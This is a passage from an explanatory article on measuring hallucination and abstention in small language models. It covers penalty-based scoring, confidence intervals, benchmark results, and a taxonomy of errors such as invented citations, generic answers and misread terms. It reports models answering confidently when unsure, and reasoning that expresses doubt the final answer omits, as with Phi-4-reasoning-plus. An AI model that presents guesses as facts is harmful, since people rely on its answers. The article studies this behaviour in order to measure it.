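GPT-4o is second on accuracy but sixth at a penalty of 1, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which got far fewer questions right and attempted only a quarter of them. The third, fourth and fifth places at that penalty are so close that Ravikumar treats them as a tie. At a penalty of 2, o1-preview drops from first to fifth and the two most cautious models lead. As the penalty grows, the ranking depends more on the number of wrong answers. The silent program scores higher than all eight models at both penalties because each model got fewer than half of its attempted questions right.

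SimpleQA's questions don't mention a penalty, so these figures show how the models would score when answering as they usually do. Some of the models might have abstained more often if the questions had stated the rule.

One objection is that the penalty is arbitrary, so whoever sets it partly decides which model ranks highest. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of their index might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while a program that refused every question would still score 0. No single penalty suits every use, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test that states one is less like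 ordinary use.

Plain accuracy is open to the same objection, because it sets the penalty for wrong answers at zero, which is also a choice and a strange one for medical or legal questions. Ravikumar proposes publishing the ranking over a range of thresholds. This is less work than it may seem, because any rule that ranks a correct answer above an abstention, and an abstention at least as high as a wrong answer, orders models in the same way as some value of the threshold t. Readers can then look up the threshold that matches how they weigh wrong answers against abstentions.

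### When hallucination rates can't be compared

The hallucination rate divides a model's wrong answers by the number of questions it failed to answer correctly, so the denominator differs from model to model. Suppose further training teaches model B the answers to 200 of the 590 questions on which it abstained, and nothing else changes. Its accuracy rises from 11% to 31%. It still gives 300 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate rises from 34% to 43% because the denominator falls from 890 to 690.

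The kind of question matters as well as the number. Imagine a test with 500 questions about familiar subjects and 500 about obscure ones. A small model gets 100 of the familiar questions right, a large model gets 400, and neither gets any of the obscure ones right. Both models give a wrong answer instead of refusing on 80% of the familiar questions they miss, because the names seem familiar, and on 20% of the obscure ones.

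| | Missed, familiar | Missed, obscure | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 400 | 500 | 320 + 100 = 420 | 420/900 = 47% |
| Large model | 100 | 500 | 80 + 100 = 180 | 180/600 = 30% |

A much larger share of the small model's misses are wrong answers rather than refusals, but only because it misses more of the questions that both models tend to answer instead of refusing. One remedy is to calculate this share only on the questions that both models missed. Another, in line with Ravikumar's advice on reporting abstentions, is to report it separately for each subject or difficulty level.

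Accuracy among attempted questions has a similar weakness because each model's refusals determine which questions are counted. A model that answers only the easiest tenth of a test may look better than one that attempts half of it. Comparing the share of all questions that each model answers wrongly avoids both problems, since the denominator is the same for every model.

### Where generic answers go

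None of these formulas has a category for generic answers, so the scores can depend on how the judge labels them. Suppose 100 of model B's 590 abstentions were generic answers instead. If the judge grades them as wrong, as AA-Omniscience's rules probably require, model B's hallucination rate rises from 34% to 45% and its index falls from −19 to −29. If the judge grades them as partly correct, neither score changes, because both formulas treat partly correct answers the same as abstentions.

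Even a single grading prompt can leave it unclear how to label an answer. Under the prompt in *Cortex*, an "incomplete" answer counts as incorrect, but one that is "too vague to make a factual claim" counts as not attempted. Many generic answers are incomplete but do make a factual claim.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that correct, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories, and that they ignore how far off a wrong answer is. For small models that often reply in generalities, a sensible fix is to count generic answers separately and calculate the score twice, once treating them as abstentions and once as wrong answers. If two models swap places between the two scores, their ranking depends on how generic answers are labelled rather than on what the models know.

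### Margins of error on small tests

Small models often score in single figures, and specialist tests often have only a few hundred questions. Suppose a model gets 12 of 200 questions right, which is 6%. The usual textbook margin, 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200), is 3.3 points either way. This works poorly near zero, as becomes obvious when a model gets nothing right and the formula returns a margin of exactly 0. The Wilson interval handles small shares better. For an observed share s on n questions, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

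(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With s = 0.06 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10%. The model's accuracy on a much larger set of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere in that range, so the test can't distinguish it from a model that scored 4% or 9%. Even a score of 0 out of 200 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 1.9%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many questions.

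Scores with smaller denominators are even less certain. If the same model had attempted only 30 of the 200 questions, its accuracy on attempted questions would be 12/30, or 40%, with an interval from 25% to 58%. Jackson and colleagues warn against relying on single-domain results from the public part of AA-Omniscience, which has 600 questions across six domains.

The invented models were each asked 1,000 questions. Model A's index is −56, give or take 4.5, and model B's is −19, give or take 3.8, a difference far too large to be chance. Their accuracies differ by only 3 points. If each model had received its own random set of questions, that difference would have a margin of error of 2.9 points. But both received the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise because a hard question is hard for both. If they have 80 correct answers in common, the margin shrinks to about 1.9 points.

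Researchers should therefore compare models question by question. Kalai and colleagues do so with a paired permutation test. A program randomly swaps the two models' scores on some questions and recalculates the overall difference, repeating this 200,000 times. If random swapping rarely produces a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test accounts only for chance in which questions were included. The judge's mistakes add uncertainty that more questions won't remove.

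## How often small open models answer wrongly

On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of professional knowledge, the leading small open models of early 2026 answered about 70% of the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (March 2026) compares two Qwen3.5 models with one from the previous generation. All three ran in reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its working before answering. The test's prompt encourages models to abstain.

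| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B 2507 | 12.7% | 73% | 84% | −61 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.8% | 70% | 80% | −57 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14.7% | 70% | 82% | −56 |

The wrong-answer shares follow from the other columns. Of the answers that the two newer models gave, only about one in six was right.

The new generation improved far more at other tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 18 to 27 on the firm's general index, while its accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose by 0.1 percentage points. Its AA-Omniscience index improved mainly because it gave fewer wrong answers. The 9-billion-parameter model answered about two more questions per hundred correctly than the 4-billion-parameter model, but it gave just as many wrong answers.

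Models several times larger still scored well below GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience. By April 2026, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B had both matched a version of GPT-5 on the general index, but Artificial Analysis scored them at −45 and −42 on AA-Omniscience, compared with −10 for GPT-5. The largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30.

Newer small models have since overtaken these in general ability, though general ability is weak evidence of recall. Artificial Analysis now ranks K2 Horizon 3.7B and MiniCPM5-2B highest among open models of up to 4 billion parameters, but Qwen3 4B 2507 is still fourth. Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B lead the class from 4 to 40 billion.

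### Phi-4-reasoning-plus on 39 obscure questions

Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, almost never abstained in the *FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025). It answered 27.6% of the questions correctly and 69.9% wrongly, and did not attempt 2.6%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, was above 96%.

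Team members wrote more than 100 short questions about niche subjects they knew well. One question was how many goals the footballer Sun Jihai scored in the Premier League. They kept 39 questions that were clear and had credible sources, and that at least one model had failed to answer correctly in a trial. Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered each question four times, and GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers using SimpleQA's instructions.

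The report's 2.5-point margin for Phi's accuracy covers only the variation between runs. With 39 questions, the Wilson interval is much wider, from about 16% to 43%. Phi's lack of abstentions is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, because OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, at its low reasoning setting, declined a third of the same questions and answered only 7% wrongly.

### Knowledge grows with size, but abstention need not

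A larger model might make fewer errors because it knows more or because it is more willing to say that it doesn't know. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measures the two separately with questions about the video game Minecraft. The answers to 700 of the questions were in the game's wiki on 31 March 2025. Another 300 questions are about features on wiki pages created later, so a model should say that it doesn't know. One of these is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The correct answer is 4, but Llama 3.3 70B, given no documents, answered 8.

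Across 20 open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate on the answerable questions (a rank correlation of 0.60). Size was not significantly correlated with how often models correctly abstained on the unanswerable ones (−0.24). The models were given five retrieved wiki passages for each question, so these correlations don't directly describe closed-book answering.

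Thakur and colleagues also ran every model without retrieval, and the table shows the results for two model families. Accuracy includes half credit for partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct abstention | Accuracy, reasoning on | Correct abstention, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.7% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.1% | 9.0% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.6% | 14.0% | – | – |
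| Qwen3 4B | 12.3% | 27.3% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 23.0% | 12.2% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.6% | 40.3% | 16.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.6% | 21.0% | 20.3% | 10.5% |

With reasoning off, accuracy rises with each increase in model size in both families, but abstention shows no consistent trend. The smallest Gemma model abstained more often than either of the two larger ones.

These abstention rates exclude replies that deny the premise, such as a claim that copper horse armour doesn't exist in the game. Thakur and colleagues don't count these denials as admissions of ignorance, because a model that wasn't trained on an item has no basis for saying the game lacks it. Without retrieval, denials made up 32% of all replies to the unanswerable questions. That share might have been lower if the prompt had mentioned that the game could contain newer items.

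Results on AA-Omniscience also suggest that a small model can be cautious. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis listed G9v3-3B, with 3 billion parameters, at a hallucination rate of 12%, the second-lowest after MiniCPM5-1B. A model from the same family with 39 billion parameters was third, at 13%.

### Four small models under a stated penalty

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether small open models follow the kind of scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues want testers to state in the prompt. One part of the study used 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified and four instruction-tuned models: OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Their developers publish the models from each stage of post-training, as well as the final versions.

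Each model received every question in three different prompts. One contained only the question. Another also told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and said that an abstention would count as 75% correct. The third used 90% instead. These thresholds correspond to penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The models always chose the most probable token, and the software cut off replies at 256 tokens.

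| Model | Correct, no rule | Wrong, no rule | Abstained, no rule | Abstained, 75% rule | Abstained, 90% rule | Cut off, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 6% | 74% | 20% | 88% | 86% | 27% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 6% | 92% | 2% | 11% | 12% | 0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 11% | 85% | 4% | 24% | 22% | 1% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 6% | 88% | 6% | 18% | 20% | 2% |

The wrong-answer shares exclude correct answers and abstentions. They are higher than Qwen3.5's on AA-Omniscience, but the question-only prompt didn't encourage models to abstain.

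Under the 75% rule, OLMo 3 answered only 24 questions and got all of them wrong. Each wrong answer lost 3 points, so its average score was −0.36 per question. A program that always abstains would score 0. The other three models still answered most questions and scored between −1.95 and −2.47. Under the 90% rule, OLMo 3 scored −1.17 and the others scored between −6.17 and −7.33.

OLMo 3's score of −0.36 is close to the −0.31 that Kalai and colleagues reported for GPT-5 at the same threshold, though they used the full SimpleQA and a different grader. The similarity is misleading because GPT-5 had answered about half of SimpleQA correctly when wrong answers carried no penalty, while OLMo 3 kept its score near zero by declining almost every question.

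Cut-off replies make OLMo 3's figures less certain. The grader judged these replies as they stood, so part of OLMo 3's 20% abstention rate without a rule may come from replies that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. On a larger set of 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, the limit cut off 11% of OLMo 3's replies under the 75% rule. Its score there was −0.23, but it would have been −0.14 if all the cut-off replies had counted as abstentions and −0.48 if they had all counted as wrong.

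When the other three models abstained, they rarely did so explicitly. A program that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence found almost no abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 or SmolLM3. The grader, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, labelled each reply by its content, so the replies it counted as abstentions may include vague answers and admissions of ignorance after the first sentence. Its labels agreed with checked labels on 97% of 240 replies to the larger set.

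### Why more abstention did not mean obeying the rule

A model that follows the rule should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises. When the threshold rose from 75% to 90%, OLMo 2 and SmolLM3 each answered three fewer of the 200 questions, OLMo 3 answered three more, and Tulu 3 answered six more. Only Tulu 3's increase is too large to attribute easily to chance.

Moon then tested 12 models, one from each of three training stages in each of the four families, on 500 of the TriviaQA and PopQA questions. Half the prompts ended with the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

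| Prompt | No rule | 50% rule | 75% rule | 90% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91% under the 75% rule, and from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no rule. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by about 5 points without the line and by 1 point with it. A researcher who had tested only the 75% rule with the extra line might have concluded that the high penalty made these models cautious.

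Other wordings of the 75% rule also changed the abstention rate a lot. The rate was 24% when the rule was stated as a 3-point penalty, and 35% and 10% with two paraphrases. It was 55% when the models were permitted to say "I don't know" with no threshold.

Individual decisions are stronger evidence that models don't obey the stated threshold. A model that obeys it, and whose estimate of its chance of being right stays the same, can't decline a question at 50% and then answer it at 90%. Moon looked for such reversals across five thresholds from 50% to 99%, without the extra line. OLMo 3 reversed itself on 40% of the questions, and the average across the 12 models was 13.5%. Moon acknowledges that the stated threshold might have changed a model's estimate, and that some decisions might be erratic.

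With the extra line, reversals almost disappeared because the models declined nearly everything, answering only 7% of the questions. That would be consistent with the rule if they greatly underestimated their accuracy and believed that almost every answer had less than an even chance of being right. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, converted the reply into a probability using answers already graded, and had software discard answers below the threshold. At a 50% threshold, this procedure kept answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right.

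Moon also tested the models without requiring them to estimate the probability that they were correct. For 50 questions, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked it whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, a model should answer under the 50% rule and abstain under the 90% rule. The 12 models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

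Two larger models did better on this test. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46, and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 scored 0.31 on a smaller sample of 20 questions. But when they answered questions in the ordinary way, with the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points. Being able to apply a threshold to a supplied probability evidently isn't enough to make a model follow one when it answers questions.

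Larger models didn't reliably abstain more often or follow the scoring rule more closely. Without the extra line, OLMo 2 abstained on 6% of the questions under the 75% rule at 7 billion parameters and 36% at 32 billion, while OLMo 3 abstained on 70% at 7 billion and 67% at 32 billion. The larger OLMo 2 scored +0.33 under that rule, better than always abstaining, but it abstained slightly less under the 90% rule than under the 50% rule. A model can score well because it answers more questions correctly, even if the size of the penalty has little effect on how often it abstains.

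Training OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer, with thresholds of 50% and 90%, made it cautious. That caution was unreliable when the threshold or prompt changed. At an unfamiliar threshold of 30%, the retrained model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 50%. At 75%, it answered just 1%, but this rose to more than 90% when it was asked to reply in a few words. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but it also lost its caution when asked for a short reply.

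### What reasoning changes

Reasoning often makes small models less likely to abstain from questions they can't answer, and it doesn't reliably improve their recall. Thakur and colleagues compared 13 models with reasoning switched on and off. Without retrieval, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight models and significantly increased it in none. Qwen3 14B's correct abstention rate fell from 40% to 16%, and none of the four Qwen3 sizes in the table became more accurate.

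When models stopped abstaining, they mostly denied that the item existed. The finding would change if denials counted as abstentions, so it partly reflects how models decline a question. An unfamiliar item in a game also differs from a fact that a model might work out with more thought.

Moon found a similar drop in OLMo 3 Think, the reasoning model in the OLMo 3 family. On 100 questions under the 75% rule, it abstained on 35%, compared with 69% for OLMo 3 7B Instruct. The 35% is inflated because Moon counted as abstentions 17 replies that reached the 4,096-token limit while the model was still reasoning.

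A model can express doubts in its reasoning that it leaves out of its answer. In the FlagEval tests, GPT-4.1 mini classified 79% of the reasoning written by Phi-4-reasoning-plus as showing guessing. In 90% of cases, the answer and the reasoning differed in certainty. Reasoning doesn't always make a model decline fewer questions. In the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, declined 15% of the questions with reasoning and 8% without. Still, a buyer choosing a small model shouldn't assume that turning on reasoning will prevent false answers.

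### What compression changes

There is little evidence on how storing a model in 4 bits changes its closed-book errors. Moon tested a milder compression, running OLMo 3 7B in 8 bits on the 500 questions. Under the 75% rule, abstention fell by about 3 points and the overall score dropped slightly. A change of that size could reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

Artificial Analysis now tests compressed versions of models directly. Its *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* covers models that fit in 8 gigabytes of memory, using builds of 4 bits or fewer, and includes both accuracy and hallucination on AA-Omniscience. Its *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* warns that these scores can differ from the same model's scores elsewhere on the site.

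However, the difference between a model's phone score and its usual score wouldn't isolate the effect of compression, because the phone tests also limit the context to 16,000 tokens, which can cut off a long chain of reasoning. That limit matters for the small Qwen3.5 models, which wrote more than twice as many tokens as the 27-billion-parameter version on the general index. To measure the effect of compression, a tester would need to run the compressed and uncompressed versions of a model on the same questions with the same prompt and token limit.

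### Figures from different tests

Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered 27.6% of the FlagEval questions correctly and Qwen3.5 9B answered 14.7% of AA-Omniscience correctly, but these scores don't show that Phi knows more, because accuracy depends heavily on the choice of questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 61.5% of the FlagEval questions correctly and 20.6% of SimpleQA, although the FlagEval team had imitated SimpleQA's style and used its grading instructions. The team removed only questions that every model in the trial could answer, which left an easier set than SimpleQA's.

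AA-Omniscience scores may not be comparable across versions of the benchmark. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes the drop to the new question set, not to changes in the models. The March and April results for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 come from the older version, so comparing them with a newer model's v1.1 score would make the newer model look worse than it is.

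Running a new small model and an older one on the same public questions can give a fair comparison. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private parts of v1.1 had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points. Both models would need the same prompt, since adding a single line changed abstention by 71 points in Moon's experiment.

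## Failure patterns in domain questions

The share of wrong answers measures how often a model fails but not what kinds of errors it makes. Two models can each miss 70% of a pharmacology test, one by naming the wrong drugs and the other by replying with generalities. The first is more dangerous, and a developer would need a different remedy for each.

Researchers have no standard classification of these failures, so the table uses a working one that sorts replies by what a grader can see in them rather than by cause. Several of its examples answer the question of which genes cause hereditary multiple osteochondromas, an inherited condition in which benign tumours grow on the bones. The reference answer is "EXT1 and EXT2". The last column rates the evidence that small models fail in this way without context.

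| Failure | Example | Containment check | Judge with the reference | Evidence for small closed-book models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item of the right kind | "GNAS" | Rejects | Rejects | Good |
| Invented specifics | A citation of a paper that doesn't exist | Rejects | Rejects, if the citation is what the question asked for | Good for citations |
| Generic answer | "Inherited mutations that affect bone growth" | Rejects | Wrong or not attempted, depending on the rubric | Examples, few counts |
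| Everyday meaning of a specialist term | A reactor "poison" is a toxic chemical (it is a material that absorbs neutrons) | Rejects | Rejects | Inferred from large models |
| Outdated fact | A dose from a guideline that has since changed | Depends on the date of the reference | Depends on the date of the reference | Almost none |
| Accepted false premise | "1921", for the year of Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize (she won two) | Rejects, along with many valid corrections | Rejects, if the reference says the premise is false | Indirect |
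| Correct answer with false additions | "EXT1 and EXT2, discovered in 1962" | Accepts | Usually accepts | Additions common, seldom checked |
| Omission | "EXT1" | Rejects, but a two-way check accepts | Partly correct or wrong | One study, graded without references |
| Irrelevant, repetitive or badly formatted text | "Yes, no, maybe" | Accepts | Rejects | Good, but mostly with passages supplied |

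### Wrong items and invented specifics

*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested four open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on 100 consumer-health questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano for comparison. Each model answered every question ten times, in at most six sentences, and was told to say if it was uncertain. MedGemma 1.5 4B, a Google model with extra medical training, wrongly attributed a bone condition to GNAS. Because GNAS is a real gene and mutations in it cause other bone disorders, a patient would have little reason to doubt the answer.

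Over ten runs on this question, the judge, gpt-oss-20b, gave MedGemma an average score of 0.00 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 nano, which named the right genes, an average of 0.92. Token F1 was slightly higher for MedGemma (0.27) than for GPT-4.1 nano (0.25) because MedGemma's answer shared more general wording with the reference. The permit example showed that such a reversal could happen.

Small models have wrong-answer rates of 70% or more on tests of short factual answers. Most of these tests ask for a name, a date or a number, so wrong items probably make up much of the error. Inventions are harder to count because the grader has to show that something doesn't exist. This is easier for citations because public databases list real ones.

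In *ArxEval*, Sinha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested 15 open-weight models with 7 to 22 billion parameters. For each prompt, they scrambled together the words of two real paper titles and asked for only the titles and DOIs (permanent publication identifiers) of two related papers. They ran 265 prompts per model and looked up every DOI in four databases. Mistral 7B produced 425 DOIs, of which 109 existed. Qwen2.5 7B had the highest share of real DOIs, at 41%. Across all the models, about 500 DOIs were real, but none belonged to the paper whose title the model had given.

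The same test found both wrong items (real DOIs attached to the wrong papers) and inventions (DOIs that nobody ever issued). But the match rate of exactly zero may reflect how titles were compared. Sinha and colleagues don't describe their method, and a strict comparison would reject a title with one word out of place. Some models also gave far fewer than the 530 DOIs they should have. Gemma 2 9B gave one and Qwen2.5 14B gave four. The published counts don't distinguish a model that declined from one that listed titles without identifiers, so they are weak evidence of which model is the most honest.

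A real citation can also fail to support the claim. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but describes the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when its questions must have answers that don't change. They tested frontier models on law, research, medicine and programming, and graded each claim on whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. Their automatic judge agreed with people 97% of the time on existence but only 88% on support, which requires reading the source. In programming, they looked for made-up packages and functions, such as the package "pandas-pro". Small models know less and are unlikely to do better, but this is an inference.

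### Generic answers and omissions

One way to recognise a generic answer is to check whether it would fit a related question just as well. "Inherited mutations that affect bone growth" is generic because it would suit dozens of diseases, while "EXT1" is specific but incomplete, so it counts as an omission. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a test in which models answer from hospital records, similarly gives 0 to a reply that fails to address the question, 1 to a reply that has the right core but lacks a detail, and 2 to a complete reply.

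A generic answer can look cautious. Buskila describes a question about whether alprazolam, an anxiety drug, can lower blood pressure. According to the reference, it did so as well as a standard drug in certain emergency patients. Gemma 3 4B answered yes and averaged 0.83. GPT-4.1 nano replied that doctors don't typically use or recommend the drug for high blood pressure, and it averaged 0.04. Buskila considers the second reply more careful and attributes its low score to the narrow reference. The reply may well be sound medical advice, but it addresses whether doctors prescribe alprazolam for high blood pressure, not whether the drug lowers it, so a low score is defensible. A separate label for generic answers would let a grader avoid calling this reply either false or correct.

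Similarity scores can fail to reveal hallucination. In the other half of *ArxEval*, the models received one scrambled title at a time with the request "Tell me about this research paper". Sinha and colleagues compared each reply with the paper's real abstract using three similarity scores, which averaged between 0.48 and 0.59 per model. A vague paragraph about the right subject or a confident account of findings that the paper never reported could get such a score. They also give no baseline for replies compared with the wrong papers' abstracts, so the scores don't show how much the models knew about the papers.

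Few studies count generic answers separately, so it is unclear how common they are in small models. The count matters when a developer trains a model to hallucinate less, because the model may learn to replace wrong names with generalities. Its share of wrong answers can then fall by 20 percentage points even though it answers no more questions correctly.

### Specialist terms read in their everyday sense

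Many fields give familiar words and abbreviations new meanings. To a cardiologist, MS can mean mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, while most people would think of multiple sclerosis.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, measured what happens when a model sees a locally defined word without its definition. They wrote vocabularies for a fictional trading desk and a fictional restaurant group, then asked four-option questions about passages that used the terms. The table shows the share of 456 questions that two large models got wrong.

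| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The models made more errors on redefined words than on invented words they had never seen. A redefined word still has a familiar meaning, which a model can use by mistake.

These errors are often stable, meaning the model gives the same wrong answer every time. On a larger set of 761 questions, DeepSeek got 229 wrong. Wu and Xiao then sampled ten more answers to each question at a temperature of 1. In 93 of the 229 cases, all ten repeated the original error, and in 142 a majority vote was still wrong. Voting failed to correct 65% of the errors on redefined words and 43% of those on words with their usual meaning. MedGemma's ten near-zero scores on the gene question suggest that small models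 make stable errors too, though this is only one example.

Supplying the definition of the term raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the 761 questions from 70% to 97%. When DeepSeek first wrote its own explanation of the term, accuracy reached only 71%, because the explanations fixed 86 errors but caused 79 new ones. Telling a model to define its terms before answering is therefore unlikely to help when it has the wrong definition in mind. Supplied definitions helped less with real contracts, raising GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy on 1,500 questions from 79% to 84%. In one agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names in an exhibit, and the model misread a clause about them until it was given that definition.

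The models that answered were large and had a passage to read, unlike small models in closed-book use. Small models were used only to predict which questions would be difficult. Qwen2.5 7B saw the questions without definitions, and when it gave the correct option a low probability, the larger models were more likely to get the question wrong. This suggests small and large models struggle with the same questions. But the prediction worked even better for words with their usual meaning, so it isn't specific evidence of misread terms. A small model probably misreads redefined terms at least as often as a large one, and a test of 50 such terms from a single field would be enough to check.

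String comparison normally rejects an answer based on a misread term. But on a yes/no question, a model can misread the term and still give the right answer. A judge needs the reference most here, because it may misread the term too. DeepSeek made 78% of the errors that GPT-6 Astra made on the same questions.

### Outdated facts and false premises

An answer that was correct when the model was trained becomes outdated when the fact changes. How often small models give such answers is unknown, partly because tests such as SimpleQA exclude facts that change. Fan and colleagues treat stale training data as a separate issue from hallucination. Some of the answers models give on tests of current law or medicine must be outdated, but graders label them simply as wrong. To identify them, an annotator has to check whether an earlier edition of the guideline or statute supports the answer. The answer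 key can also become outdated, in which case both a string comparison and a judge will accept a drug's old dose and reject the new one.

There is slightly more evidence on false premises. *ArxEval* comes close to testing them by presenting scrambled paper titles as if they were real. The premise is only half false, however, because an able reader could unscramble the title and find the paper. *MISHAP-Bench*, the best-designed test described so far, concerns audio recordings.

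Models also reject true premises, as when they answered that recent Minecraft items did not exist. Training a model to challenge doubtful premises might make this error more common, so a test of false premises should include unfamiliar questions with true premises.

### Extra details and broken output

Models often add details to a correct answer. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal, S and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 7B on questions about a software library called Lamini. GPT-4 compared the trained model's test answers with reference answers and labelled 44% correct, 38% correct with extra details and 18% wrong. The extra details had to be relevant, but GPT-4 had no source for checking whether they were true. False additions could therefore have gone unnoticed in that 38% of answers, but the labels don't show how many contained one.

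The smallest models often fail to give an answer that can be judged true or false. Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026), in *Models for minimalist RAG*, tested models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on questions that came with passages. Llama 3.2 1B replied to 321 of 500 yes/no/maybe questions by listing all three options. Simple matching counted these replies as correct, which gave the model an apparent accuracy of 80%. Pythia, with about 1 billion parameters, repeated part of its instructions in 276 of 500 replies. Because the instructions included the word "yes", it scored 44%, but only 9% without the repeated text. Phi-1.5 invented extra options C and D before choosing between A and B.

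Bad formatting caused wrong answers to be scored as correct here, the reverse of the earlier examples. A program that reads only the text after a marker such as "Answer:" and rejects replies with more than one option avoids most of these errors. The passages may have encouraged some of the copying, but a model can list every option without a passage.

### A German medical study with separate labels

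Most studies give each answer one label, but Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, used GPT-4.1 to make 14 yes/no judgments about each answer, including hallucination, omission, contradiction, overconfidence, verbosity and language mixing. They compared Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B before and after extra medical training, using 216 medical questions machine-translated into German.

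The training text consisted of 7.3 million medical documents, totaling 5.1 billion words, filtered from a collection of German web pages. Each model trained on this text twice. It was then merged with the original instruction-tuned model by interpolating their parameters, to restore its ability to follow requests.

In both 7-billion-parameter models, GPT-4.1 found fewer hallucinations and omissions after the training, and far fewer contradictions and cases of overconfidence. But Mistral 7B unexpectedly switched languages in 207 of its 216 replies, up from 12. Its replies with spelling mistakes rose from 85 to 125, while Qwen's fell from 118 to 41. Both models became wordier as they left out less. The 24-billion-parameter model hardly changed on any label.

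GPT-4.1 had no reference answers, so it had to rely on its own knowledge to judge whether a detail was made up. The solar-cell study found that judges without references miss many errors. A fall in the hallucinations that GPT-4.1 detects could therefore mean that the answers became more accurate, more convincing, or both.

### Whether domain training reduces fabrication

Doll and colleagues' exam results support the more favourable interpretation. On four German multiple-choice medical tests, average accuracy rose from 49.7% to 56.5% for Mistral 7B and from 59.1% to 65.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. The answers were scored against an answer key, so an authoritative tone could not have raised the scores.

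However, training on general German text seems to have helped Qwen about as much as the medical content did. A control version trained on the same amount of unfiltered German web text achieved more than half of the gain, reaching 62.9%. The remaining 2.4 points are barely larger than the standard errors of the two scores.

Multiple-choice scores may also overstate what a model can recall. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) asked 12 models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the options. The two medically trained models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, had the largest drops, at 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points, which left the 4B model at about 39%. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes a model rely more on the options. However, MedGemma 4B's drop was close to the average on one of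 the three question sets, and the study didn't include general models from the same family for comparison.

Buskila compared a medically trained model with a general-purpose model of the same size and found no benefit from the medical training. MedGemma 1.5 4B had judge scores of 0.45 and 0.64 on two sets of health questions, while Gemma 3 4B, the general-purpose model, had 0.46 and 0.68. Gemma 3 12B, which also had no special medical training, scored 0.58 and 0.74. Each set had 50 questions, giving margins of error of about ±0.1, so Buskila could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

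Medical training may also do little to make models abstain when unsure. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual medical test, prompted models not to answer multiple-choice questions if they were unsure. Medical models consistently had low abstention rates, while small general-purpose models did moderately well.

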